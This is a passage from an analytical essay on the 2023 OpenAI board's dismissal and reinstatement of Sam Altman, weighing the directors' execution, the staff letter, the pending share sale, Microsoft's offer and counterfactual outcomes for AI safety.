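The forecast was bad but understandable. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and about 770 by November, so roughly half had joined after ChatGPT made the company famous. Meanwhile, according to a profile published the day after the dismissal, Sutskever had recently described his new focus as preventing a superintelligent AI from going rogue (Fortune, 2023). He probably knew the mood of the old research laboratory much better than that of the sales, product and engineering teams around it.

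The memos may also have misled him. Murati, his main source, was one of a few senior people who saw Altman's management closely. Most of the staff saw a founder who had just made their company world-famous and was about to let them sell shares. Executives' complaints are good evidence of how a chief executive treats them, but little evidence of whether other staff mind.

At Friday's meeting an employee asked whether the dismissal was a coup. The Information reported that Sutskever said he could understand the choice of word but disagreed with it, because the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. When asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he agreed that there was something "not ideal" about it. His answer was honest but a poor defence of the decision, because the staff believed that they were serving the mission too, and he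 gave them no example of anything Altman had done to endanger it.

Three senior researchers resigned that evening, including Jakub Pachocki. Sutskever had written in his memo that Altman had misled Pachocki and pitted him against Sutskever. Pachocki evidently did not think his grievance justified removing Altman.

Sutskever held out through the weekend. Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with him at the office. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding at OpenAI's offices in 2019. "You're a good person," she said, "you can fix this." On Monday morning he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and Hetzner and Ivanova reported that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned.

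In his deposition he denied worrying about his own shares. At the trial in 2026 he said he felt he had put his life into the company and "didn't want it to be destroyed", WIRED reported. I find this believable. He had an enormous financial stake, but he had the same stake when he voted on the Thursday. The change since then was that the staff might leave.

The board had only four members after Friday, so the three outside directors could still have outvoted Sutskever when he reversed his position, and the bylaws even allowed them to remove him. But they had lost the only director who had influence with the researchers.

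The four also seem never to have agreed on how much damage they would accept. Toner thought that losing the company that weekend could be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever did not. This was the most important contingency they faced, and they could have discussed it beforehand without involving anyone else. If one of them had asked, "Do we still do this if most of the staff threaten to leave?", Sutskever might have voted differently on the Thursday, or the others might have realised that his vote depended on a prediction he had never tested.

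### The search for a successor

By Sunday the directors were negotiating with Altman about his return while looking for his replacement. This confused even Altman. When Murati told him that the board had explained to her why he could not be chief executive, he asked why it had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

The Information reported that at least two people turned down the chief executive job. They were Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also declined when the directors raised the possibility of a merger. By then a new chief executive would have inherited a staff in revolt, investors who wanted his predecessor back, and a board that might not last the week. If the directors had approached candidates at the beginning of November, the job would have been much more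 attractive, and they could have asked for references.

Emmett Shear wrote on X that he accepted the job on the Sunday after thinking about it for a few hours. Murati described him to Altman as a "rando twitch guy". This was unkind, since he had run Twitch for more than a decade, much of it as a subsidiary of Amazon, and knew something about running a company tied to a much larger one. But he had never led an AI laboratory, and OpenAI's staff had no reason to trust him. The Verge reported that employees refused to attend the meeting the company had called to introduce him.

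He had also written in September 2023 that he favoured slowing AI development, and that if the current speed was ten, the aim should be one or two. He was probably right that no dispute over safety had caused the dismissal, but these views made him a poor messenger for a board trying to show that it had no quarrel with Altman about speed.

Even Shear had a connection to Altman, since both were in the first group of founders that Y Combinator funded, in 2005. Almost anyone qualified to run OpenAI was likely to know Altman, do business with him or have taken his money, so approaching any candidate early carried some risk.

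Nvidia's change of leadership shows the value of having a willing interim chief executive. On 12 November 2026 the company announced that Jensen Huang had resigned after 33 years as chief executive. The board named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and began looking for a successor inside and outside the company, according to 中国企业家杂志, which drew the comparison with OpenAI. Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's departure, so it explained even less than OpenAI's directors had. But silence was much easier for Nvidia because Huang had resigned and was not calling employees from his house. OpenAI's directors were removing a man who was certain to fight, so they needed a stronger successor than Nvidia did.

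### The charge of inexperience

Nadella told the jury that the dismissal was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". He said a director should have contacted him beforehand, as the head of OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner, Courthouse News reported. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI board member, told The New Yorker that the directors were "a bunch of J.V. people who've never done anything, to be blunt", referring to junior varsity, an American school's second-string team.

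Neither Nadella nor Yoon is neutral. Nadella's company was a defendant, and he had spent that weekend coordinating with Altman. Yoon thinks Altman believes his own sales pitches and is not a villain, so she was unlikely to admire the people who fired him. Her description is also wrong about D'Angelo, who was Facebook's chief technology officer before he founded Quora. The directors' inexperience is not evidence that they misjudged Altman. Pozner told MacLellan that the board may have made the right decision and undermined it by carrying it out poorly.

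The charge of inexperience is fair, though, as a criticism of the execution, and Sutskever made it too. Someone who had been through a contested dismissal would have asked on the first day who was going to run the company and whether that person would defend the decision in public. Directors who lack such experience can hire a retired chairman or a crisis adviser for a month.

The directors answer that every additional person was another possible leak. That is true, but some people are much more likely to talk than others. Suppose a hired adviser, bound to confidentiality and unconnected with OpenAI, has a 1 per cent chance of giving the plan away, and an executive who works for Altman every day has a 15 per cent chance. Consulting three advisers would then carry a risk of about 3 per cent, and consulting three executives about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a well-connected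 adviser in San Francisco might be riskier than this, but I think the need for secrecy justified keeping the executives out and did not justify having so little expert help.

### What the directors could have prepared in secret

The four directors could have prepared a fallback in an evening. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. One of them would surely have written that the staff had followed Altman out, and perhaps that Microsoft had hired them. The directors could then have settled what to offer if that happened, such as Altman's return without a board seat while outside lawyers investigated. They could have made that offer on the Saturday, before anyone had drafted a letter, and insisted on keeping their own seats until the lawyers reported. By the time Toner described their options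 as "Control Z", the keyboard shortcut for undoing a mistake, or letting the company fall apart, they had little left to bargain with.

Preparing the staff briefing and the plan for Microsoft also carried no risk, because the directors could have written both in advance and used them only after Altman knew. Nadella needed to reassure customers that their services would continue. A director who phoned him with that assurance, two examples of Altman's conduct and the name of a law firm would at least have given him a reason to wait. The directors could also have safely read the Microsoft contract and worked out that their largest partner would fear a collapse much less than they did. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its rights in the technology. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said.

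The directors were right not to sound out Lightcap, Kwon or the heads of research before the vote, because that would have revealed the plan to people who reported to Altman. The most they could have done was meet those executives as soon as Altman was off the call and before the announcement, with the outside directors present.

Part of the problem of finding a successor was easy to solve. The directors told Murati on the Thursday night. Having already taken the risk of telling her, they could also have asked, without adding to it, whether she would say openly the next day that she thought the decision was right. If she had said no, or that the board must first legitimise the decision, they would have learned on Thursday what they instead found out over the weekend. They could then have postponed the dismissal, at some risk that she would warn Altman, or gone ahead with a different successor.

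The board could also have prepared openly, and much earlier, for Murati's refusal. Boards commonly ask each year who would take over if the chief executive fell ill or died. Toner or D'Angelo could have asked Altman this in September without arousing much suspicion. His answer would have given the board a list of names and some idea of who could run what, though it would not have shown whether Murati would serve after a dismissal.

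D'Angelo, the other candidate, already knew of the plan to dismiss Altman. Directors sometimes step in as interim chief executive, and he had run a technology company for 14 years. Altman would certainly have raised Poe, the Quora product over which he had tried to remove D'Angelo in April, and D'Angelo would have had to stay out of any decision involving it. Some staff would have resigned rather than work for D'Angelo. But he had voted for the dismissal and knew the reasons for it, so he could have answered the question employees asked Murati and Sutskever that Friday.

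## Commercial pressure or the board's own mistakes

Even a board with a willing successor and a fallback would have depended on people who could wreck OpenAI by leaving. Commentators disagree about how much that mattered. Some think the directors did their job and were defeated by commercial pressure, while others think they had a defensible case but failed because they handled the removal badly.

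Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, blamed money in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023). She argued that the directors of a nonprofit have a special duty to its mission and may act if the chief executive is not fulfilling that mission. She wrote that OpenAI's founders had designed the board to keep profit out of such decisions, but that its employees might care more about profit. Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote that week that Big Tech had crushed the board's safety concerns in 48 hours. A news report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser likewise concluded that the technology elite and rich corporations had the upper hand over AI's future.

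Skeet and Merchant wrote before the public knew the directors' reasons. Skeet admitted she did not know how Altman had misled the board, so she was in effect defending its right to act. Merchant's premise was wrong, because the directors' complaint was about candor. But money could still have decided the outcome, whatever the board's reasons.

Skeet also conceded much to the other side. She called the board dysfunctional and thought Toner should have resigned before publishing her paper. She pointed out that OpenAI could neither do research nor release products if most of its staff left or its funding ran out. Evan Epstein, the law professor, blamed governance more generally, telling Fortune (2023) that people in Silicon Valley tend not to focus on it and that "bad governance can destroy a company".

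### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to decide, and effective control is the practical ability to enforce a decision. Economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a similar distinction in 1997 and argued that real authority tends to go to whoever has better information. OpenAI's directors were short of information before they dismissed Altman, and afterward they were short of almost all the other resources the company needed to operate.

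| What OpenAI needed | Who had the right to decide | Who could make the decision fail |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive | The directors | Candidates who refused the job, and staff who would not follow whoever took it |
| Researchers and engineers | The chief executive, under the board | Every employee, since California does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor |
| Computing | OpenAI and Microsoft, by contract | Microsoft, its exclusive cloud supplier |
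| A market for employees' shares | OpenAI, which organised the sale | Thrive and the other buyers |

Most boards can tolerate this because employees who dislike a decision usually have to leave one at a time. The directors seem to have counted on that. According to 中国企业家杂志's digest of Karen Hao's book, they believed that Murati already handled much of the daily work, that OpenAI could run without Altman, and that its fame would attract a good successor. On the Friday call they also urged Altman to support an interim chief executive, and he said he would, but within hours he was trying to return.

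On a podcast in 2024, Altman said the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* that Musk's lawyer played the clip to the jury. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Altman added that the old board had technically dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both statements were right, because the directors never lost formal control and used it to undo their own decision.

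### What the share sale meant to an employee

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees could not sell these units on a stock exchange, so they could cash them in only when the company arranged for investors to buy them. The Thrive deal offered them that chance. Thrive had invested nearly $130 million earlier in 2023 at a valuation of $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023), and the new deal valued OpenAI at almost three times as much.

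*Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Split evenly among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although employees' stakes were very unequal and other investors could sell too.

Suppose an engineer has units worth $3 million at the Thrive price and plans to sell a third of them to buy a house. When Thrive pauses the deal, she loses the million dollars she expected in December. At the valuation from earlier in the year, her whole stake would be worth about $1 million, and if most of her colleagues left, it might be worth nothing. Since Thrive has suggested that it will go ahead only if Altman returns, his return is her best chance of buying the house. Thrive could have this effect without threatening anybody, just by pausing the purchase, as any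 investor may when a company changes its leader overnight.

Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and might close the next month. Some critics have asked why the directors did not wait for it to close. If they had, Thrive would have paid for shares in a company it expected Altman to run, while the people who controlled the company were planning to dismiss him. American securities law penalises misleading omissions in share sales, and Thrive might well have sued. The directors would also have been withholding information from Thrive, much as they said Altman had withheld it from them.

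The directors could still have told the staff that they wanted the sale to go ahead and would support it at a fair price. No director has said they did this. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, that Friday, and Fortune reported that this was the first call Lightcap made.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI went beyond the $13 billion it had promised. The day after the dismissal, Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was in cloud computing. Court exhibits examined by the technology news site GeekWire include a 2019 OpenAI memo on the first investment, which gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as any merger or dissolution.

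Those rights did not include hiring or firing the chief executive. Microsoft had "zero voting rights", as one of its executives testified. But if the 2019 terms still applied, it could have blocked the merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed that weekend.

There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computers. The two companies needed each other. Microsoft's products relied on OpenAI's models, and Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff changed this. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the technology, so with the staff as well it could manage without OpenAI, which would still need Microsoft.

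Microsoft prepared the offer quickly. By Saturday evening its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, which they could file on Monday morning. In his deposition, Nadella said that taking in the OpenAI team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, an average of some $32 million per employee. At trial he acknowledged that he had offered up to $29 billion (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*), but he denied having demanded that the board reinstate Altman.

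Nadella says he offered the jobs because employees were planning to quit en masse, according to California Insider. An email that his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend supports this. Scott said a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, promising to resign. Scott did not work at OpenAI and probably heard this from Altman's side, but three senior researchers did resign on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered them jobs. So the revolt helped prompt the offer, which then made the revolt much more dangerous to the board.

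Nadella also had a defensive motive. He called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing", but thought it would be worse if they all left for Microsoft's competitors.

### The letter

Reporters counted the signatures while the total was still rising, so their figures differ. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500, and Zahn's (2023) *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* reported nearly 600. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700 of roughly 770, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported over 737. More than 700 of about 770 is therefore a safe figure, and the final share was probably around 95 per cent.

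The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and wrote that they themselves "may choose to" resign and join Microsoft. This was a softer threat than most headlines suggested, because signing did not require anyone to resign.

Money is the motive critics mention most. On the Monday, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, wrote that the board had "foolishly destroyed the chance of generational wealth" for many of the team. It guessed that Microsoft would give long-serving staff packages worth more than $10 million. But the share sale alone cannot explain the letter. OpenAI began 2023 with fewer than 400 employees, so even if all of them signed, at least 337 of the 737 signatories had joined that year. In such deals, companies often let only longer-serving staff sell, so many of these newcomers probably had little to sell in December. They still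 owned units that might be worth a lot later, so money may have influenced them too.

There is good evidence of loyalty to Altman, though it covers fewer people than signed the staff letter. The researchers who resigned on Friday gave up their jobs for him, which is more convincing than a signature. Altman had also told an interviewer earlier that year that he approved every hire himself, so most of the staff had their jobs partly because of him.

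Some people signed the letter under pressure from colleagues, who called and messaged those who hesitated. Employees also had to consider that if Altman came back, the few dozen who had refused to ask for his return would be working for him, and it would not be hard to find out who they were. The pressure grew as more people signed, because those still refusing were part of a smaller group.

The letter is mostly about the board's competence, which suggests that anger over the missing explanation was widespread. Staff had heard two accounts within a day. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Sutskever told them the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, which some took to mean the company was moving too fast. Lightcap then wrote that the removal had nothing to do with safety. Employees might reasonably have wondered how directors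 who treated the chief executive this way would treat them.

Others, like the safety researcher Rosie Campbell, feared for the company. Each new signature on the letter made a collapse more likely and gave the next person a stronger reason to sign.

Nobody has surveyed the signatories, so the proportions are unknown, and most people probably had several of these motives. A signature does not show that the signer believed Altman had been candid with the board. Sutskever signed after writing 52 pages arguing the opposite. It also does not show that the signer would have left. Resigning was a serious step for staff on work visas, for example. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, explicitly included them in his job offer.

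### Removing one factor at a time

Without a pending share sale, there would probably still have been resignations on Friday, and anger among the staff. Employees would still have owned units that lost value if the company shrank, but they would have felt less urgency without a known sum expected in a particular month. The letter would probably still have attracted a large majority.

The executives would have rebelled even without Microsoft's offer, because they were already doing so. On Sunday, before Nadella announced anything, Murati and others were pressing the directors to reinstate Altman and resign, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2023). The letter might have had almost as many names, since signing carried little risk. But without the offer, the staff could not have threatened to move together, under the same boss and with matching pay. Benioff's offer covered researchers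 willing to work on Salesforce's own AI products, so it was hardly a substitute for a whole laboratory. Altman could have started a company, but it would have needed money, computers and several months, and the directors could have waited to see who really left.

A full explanation would not have persuaded Kushner, and Murati signed the employees' letter although she had supplied most of the screenshots herself. It would have affected people who were hesitating, and in a case like this a few of them can matter a great deal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with the example of a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will riot if one person is already rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person riots and nobody joins.

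OpenAI's staff were not so finely balanced, but the executives signed early, which pushed many others to sign. So the fact that 95 per cent signed doesn't mean that 95 per cent were convinced. If 100 people had openly declined because they found the board's examples troubling, the next 100 would have found it easier to decline too.

On this reasoning, the letter would have lost the most names if the board had explained itself, and its threat would have lost the most force without Microsoft. The directors could have changed only whether they explained themselves. Their mistakes therefore made the revolt nearly unanimous by Monday, while commercial pressure made a revolt likely in the first place and so hard to resist.

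Those who blame commercial pressure can argue that a well-run dismissal would also have failed, only more slowly. Uber's case gives this some support, since large investors there wanted Travis Kalanick gone and a staff petition for his return failed. At OpenAI, investors and staff both wanted Altman back, partly because of how the company was designed. The founders had protected the board from investors but gave employees, like investors, a financial stake in the company's value. According to 中国企业家杂志, most employees signed new contracts with equity after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

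The directors could see this pressure coming, though. They knew that the sale was pending, that Microsoft supplied the computers, and how the company paid its staff, so they cannot put all the blame on commercial pressure. Perhaps no amount of preparation would have been enough, but in that case they should have chosen a less drastic measure.

### Who chose the new directors

Under the bylaws, the four directors decided who would succeed them, but on Tuesday 21 November Altman exchanged messages about candidates with three executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor: Nadella, Scott and its president, Brad Smith. GeekWire published the names after the court released them during the Musk trial. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to her, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he did so because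 of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof that Microsoft controlled a nonprofit board on which it had no seat. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. That is true, but an investor with so much influence can make its objections matter without a vote. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

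Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers was too "mercurial" and that appointing him was too risky, because he would help decide Altman's future. Summers joined the board anyway. None of the candidates Microsoft's executives praised in that discussion was on the first three-person board, though Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, joined later. Reports on the Sunday said someone from Microsoft would join the board, and on the Monday *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella had signalled a bigger role in OpenAI's governance. Microsoft ended up with a non-voting observer, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft 'Non-Voting Observer' Status*.

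Altman did not get everything either. He wrote that he would accept Summers, given their conversations, and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He lost his board seat, and D'Angelo kept his. But Altman had proposed the three directors himself, and two of them would oversee the inquiry into his conduct. A person under investigation should not help pick the investigators, even if there is no particular reason to doubt their independence, as Sutskever said of Taylor and Summers.

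### The decision to give way

Nobody could force the directors out that week. Investors had no vote, no court had intervened, and the staff could only leave. The board was still holding firm on the Monday, after most of the company had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

If the directors had continued to refuse to reinstate Altman, they would have kept the nonprofit, its control of the company, the models and a famous name, but perhaps only a few dozen employees. They could have tried to rebuild. With Microsoft's agreement, they could instead have handed what was left to another careful laboratory or closed OpenAI down. Toner, at least, had been willing to consider losing the company. The directors eventually judged that an intact OpenAI under Altman was better than any of these outcomes.

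The directors' decision to yield was about the mission, and it may have been the right one. It also complicates the claim that they lost to commercial pressure. That pressure made refusing extremely damaging, but the directors weighed the damage themselves, and they gained something by yielding. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed and the inquiry went ahead. The employees who had said they could not work for such a board went back to work.

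The directors may have had more bargaining power than they realised, because almost everybody wanted to avoid a collapse. Nadella did not want to spend $25 billion on his second choice. Thrive wanted to buy the shares that the staff wanted to sell. Altman was prepared to accept terms he thought were nonsense. The directors could have used this power to ask for something that cost the other side little money, such as a promise to publish the lawyers' findings. The terms OpenAI announced included no such promise.

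## What would have followed for AI safety had the dismissal held

Whether the directors were right to reinstate Altman depends partly on what OpenAI would have become without him. Commentators describe that alternative with great confidence, though nobody can observe it. Some think OpenAI lost a chance that week to become a safer company, and others think the board nearly handed the technology to Microsoft.

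### Reasoning about an event that did not happen

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that we can work out what would have happened if something had been different by picturing the world most like ours in which it is different. There are two such worlds in which Altman's dismissal holds. In one, staff and investors complain on the Friday and then accept the decision, perhaps because the board has explained it well. In the other, everything happens as it did until Tuesday 21 November, when the directors refuse to take him back. The board's admirers tend to picture the first and its critics the second, so they can disagree completely about the result even if they agree on all the facts.

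From either starting point, events could have gone four ways.

1. OpenAI carries on under Shear or another chief executive, with most of its staff.
2. Most of the staff follow Altman to Microsoft.
3. OpenAI merges with Anthropic.
4. OpenAI shrinks, and its people scatter among rivals and new companies.

Estimates of how likely each outcome was have to rely on what people could know in November 2023, since the directors had nothing else to go on. Later events can still help show what an outcome would have been like.

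Comparing the outcomes also requires a common standard. A reasonable one is the chance that whoever builds the most capable AI models will find out when one is dangerous and be able to hold it back. By that standard, OpenAI's survival matters only to the extent that it changes this chance.

Four things affect the chance that a dangerous model is caught and held back. The first is competition, because a company with a rival one month behind cannot delay for long without losing its lead. The second is who controls the strongest models, and whether anyone has the duty and the power to stop a release. The third is whether there are enough safety researchers, with enough computing power, to find the danger. The fourth is whether other boards are willing to overrule a chief executive, which depends partly on what happened to the last board that tried.

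### OpenAI under a new chief executive

If most of the staff had stayed, Shear would have run the company while his outside investigator worked, and the public might have had findings about Altman's candor by Christmas. To keep Shear, the directors would also have had to document their reasons for firing Altman, which they had avoided doing all weekend.

Shear favoured slowing AI development drastically, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing and money, so he could not have slowed its work nearly as much as he wanted. More realistically, OpenAI would have launched fewer products, and launched them later. Google released its Gemini models less than three weeks after the dismissal, and Musk's xAI had shown its first chatbot at the start of November, so a pause at OpenAI would have delayed the field by some months at most.

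Altman would also have been free to compete. He had willing investors, Brockman, and three senior researchers who had already resigned. OpenAI had already split once, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety concerns. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story, suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. Altman did not want to slow the race, and a split can speed it up even when the people who leave want to slow it.

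On the other three counts this outcome looks good. The nonprofit would have kept control of GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, and would have shown that it could remove the company's chief executive. Sutskever would have stayed as chief scientist and co-head of the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Other boards would have had an example to follow. Anthropic, for instance, had announced only that September that a trust whose members held no shares in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. Few companies have a similar arrangement, so the example would have mattered to only a handful of people, but they were the people with the most use for it.

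It is doubtful that this outcome was likely. On the Thursday before the dismissal, a director who didn't expect the staff to mind much would have thought it the most probable result, but by Monday night more than 700 of them had signed the letter.

The best-known forecast is Murati's statement in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart had she not acted quickly. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* uses the word "imploded". iFeng's headline claims that the company would have broken up if Altman had not returned, but Murati's quoted words were about her own intervention. An interim chief executive who defended the board that weekend would also have been intervening, and might have kept more staff.

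Her forecast still deserves weight. She ran the teams that built the products and knew who was ready to leave, and she had already testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Robertson and colleagues noted. But she was the first to sign the letter that created much of that risk, so she was not a detached observer. Her forecast was also about the company, and whether its collapse would have made AI more dangerous depends on where its staff would have gone.

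### The staff at Microsoft

If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman on the Tuesday, most of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, matching pay and computers. Paperwork and rebuilding their tools would have delayed their work, perhaps by only a few months, because Microsoft already had a licence to the technology they knew.

After that, AI development would probably have sped up. Altman would have had the resources of one of the world's richest companies without having to raise money. Nadella also wanted to move fast. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023, he said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

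The larger change would have been in who controlled the strongest models. If the same researchers had built a model as Microsoft employees, the nonprofit could not have stopped its release, and the AGI limit on Microsoft's licence would not have applied. Microsoft's directors answer to shareholders, and no cap would have limited the profits. Zilis, who was Musk's witness, recalled at trial that Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them" in relation to OpenAI, and she called this "terrifying". Nadella was trying to reassure customers that week, but if the staff had moved to Microsoft, its control would have gone further than he described.

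Microsoft had people working on responsible AI, but it had tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the joint safety panel, and in March 2023 it had closed a team for ethics in product design during layoffs. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers would have gone to Microsoft with Sutskever, who had signed the letter. OpenAI's promises to them about computing would not have bound Microsoft. Others would have preferred Anthropic, so the largest group of safety researchers would have split.

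Regulators would probably have examined Microsoft's hiring of OpenAI's staff without stopping it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI laboratory Inflection and paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence. Britain's competition authority decided that this was a merger but cleared it. OpenAI was far more valuable, so the authorities would have looked harder, but the staff would already have been working at Microsoft during the review.

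This would have been the worst of the four lessons for other boards, because the directors would have kept their seats, their bylaws and the company's name but lost nearly everything they were supposed to supervise. The actual outcome was not much more encouraging, since few directors would want to copy a board that had to reverse itself within five days.

### A merger with Anthropic

Of the four outcomes, the merger has the most sworn evidence. Sutskever testified that the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He learned of it from Toner on a call among the directors, and another call followed with Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic. He recalled that the Anthropic side was excited but raised practical difficulties. He said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly", and the proposal went no further. Reuters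 reported that he confirmed the talks at the trial in 2026.

Accounts differ on who started the talks with Anthropic. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The Information, which broke the story that week, reported that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman, and that he quickly declined because of his position at Anthropic. In a news-agency report published by TechCentral as *OpenAI board 'approached Anthropic CEO about merger'* (2023), two people briefed on the matter said he had declined both the job and the merger. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*, the board then turned to Friedman and Wang, and finally to Shear. This order suggests that the directors mainly wanted a chief executive. A merger may have come up because Amodei could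 hardly run both companies while they competed.

Witnesses also disagree about who wanted a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, giving as his only reason that he "just didn't want to". He thought the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes Toner's reply on social media after the deposition became public, in which she called part of his account false. She said she wasn't the one who made the call with Anthropic happen, and that she did not remember any director supporting a merger.

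Toner's own testimony lies somewhere between these accounts. Asked about Amodei as chief executive, she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to a passage from The Verge reprinted in AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip*. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, which is weak evidence because it is a machine-written summary of an AOL article, adds that the call took place late at night, while OpenAI's entire executive team was threatening to resign. A director willing to discuss an idea can easily sound supportive to a colleague who hates it, so Toner and Sutskever may both be reporting honestly what they remember.

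Nobody has testified to what the practical obstacles to a merger were. Marketing AI Institute attributes them to the two companies' agreements with investors, which is a good guess. Microsoft, OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, may have had a veto, while Anthropic had chosen Amazon as its main cloud provider that September and had also taken money from Google. Competition authorities would have wanted months to review a merger, and OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave within days. The institute says the deposition shows how close the companies came to merging, but they did not come very close, since the talks amounted to one short call that ended in objections.

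A merger with Anthropic would have removed the rivalry that Reuters credits with speeding up the AI boom. A single company well ahead of Google could have spent longer testing each model. A merger would also have been more in keeping with the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival than a move to Microsoft. OpenAI's superalignment researchers would have joined a company whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and together they might have formed the strongest safety group anywhere.

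But the staff wanted Altman back, and few would have accepted Amodei in his place. Most would probably have gone to Microsoft, leaving Amodei with OpenAI's models, its name and perhaps a tenth of its people. The rivalry would then have resumed between Anthropic and Microsoft.

Even a complete merger would have had a drawback, because it would have left outsiders one fewer company to compare. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Within weeks, former OpenAI researchers were publicly pressing the company to keep its own commitment to embed outside auditors. Such pressure works better when a competitor has already done what the critics are asking for.

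Altman's allies were already calling the dismissal a coup by effective altruists. If a merger had put the Amodeis in charge of OpenAI, hardly anyone, including other companies' boards, would have believed that the dismissal was about candor. Investors in those companies would have tried to keep directors with ties to effective altruism off their boards.

### A smaller OpenAI and many rivals

If the board had refused to reinstate Altman without Microsoft's offer on the table, or if Nadella had balked at the cost, OpenAI's staff would probably have left more slowly. Some would have stayed, and the rest would have gone to Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Salesforce and whatever Altman founded next.

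OpenAI would have lost perhaps a year, but that would not necessarily have left more time for safety work, because its researchers would have taken what they knew to other companies. In 2023 few people outside OpenAI knew how to train a model as good as GPT-4, so the researchers' move would have helped half a dozen companies catch up. With six companies competing closely, each would have had less time to stop and check its models than a single clear leader would. The strongest models would have ended up with whichever company hired best, and that company probably would not have been controlled by a nonprofit.

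Safety researchers might have done better than most, because Anthropic would have hired many of them, but they would have had less influence over everyone else. Other boards would have seen directors stand by their decision and be left with a small charity and an old model, and few would have wanted to repeat that.

A milder version of this happened anyway. Altman at first kept his staff together under the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", but ten months later Fortune (2024) wrote that it seemed to be "aging poorly". By then Sutskever had founded Safe Superintelligence, and Jan Leike, his co-lead on the superalignment team, had gone to Anthropic, as had OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Murati left in September 2024 and later founded her own laboratory. Several of the rivals that a collapse in 2023 would have produced therefore exist today, but they were founded one at a time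 and OpenAI survived.

### What happened under Altman

Judging the alternatives requires comparing them with what followed Altman's return. His record since 2023 is worse than what OpenAI had promised, though some of it is hard to blame on him alone.

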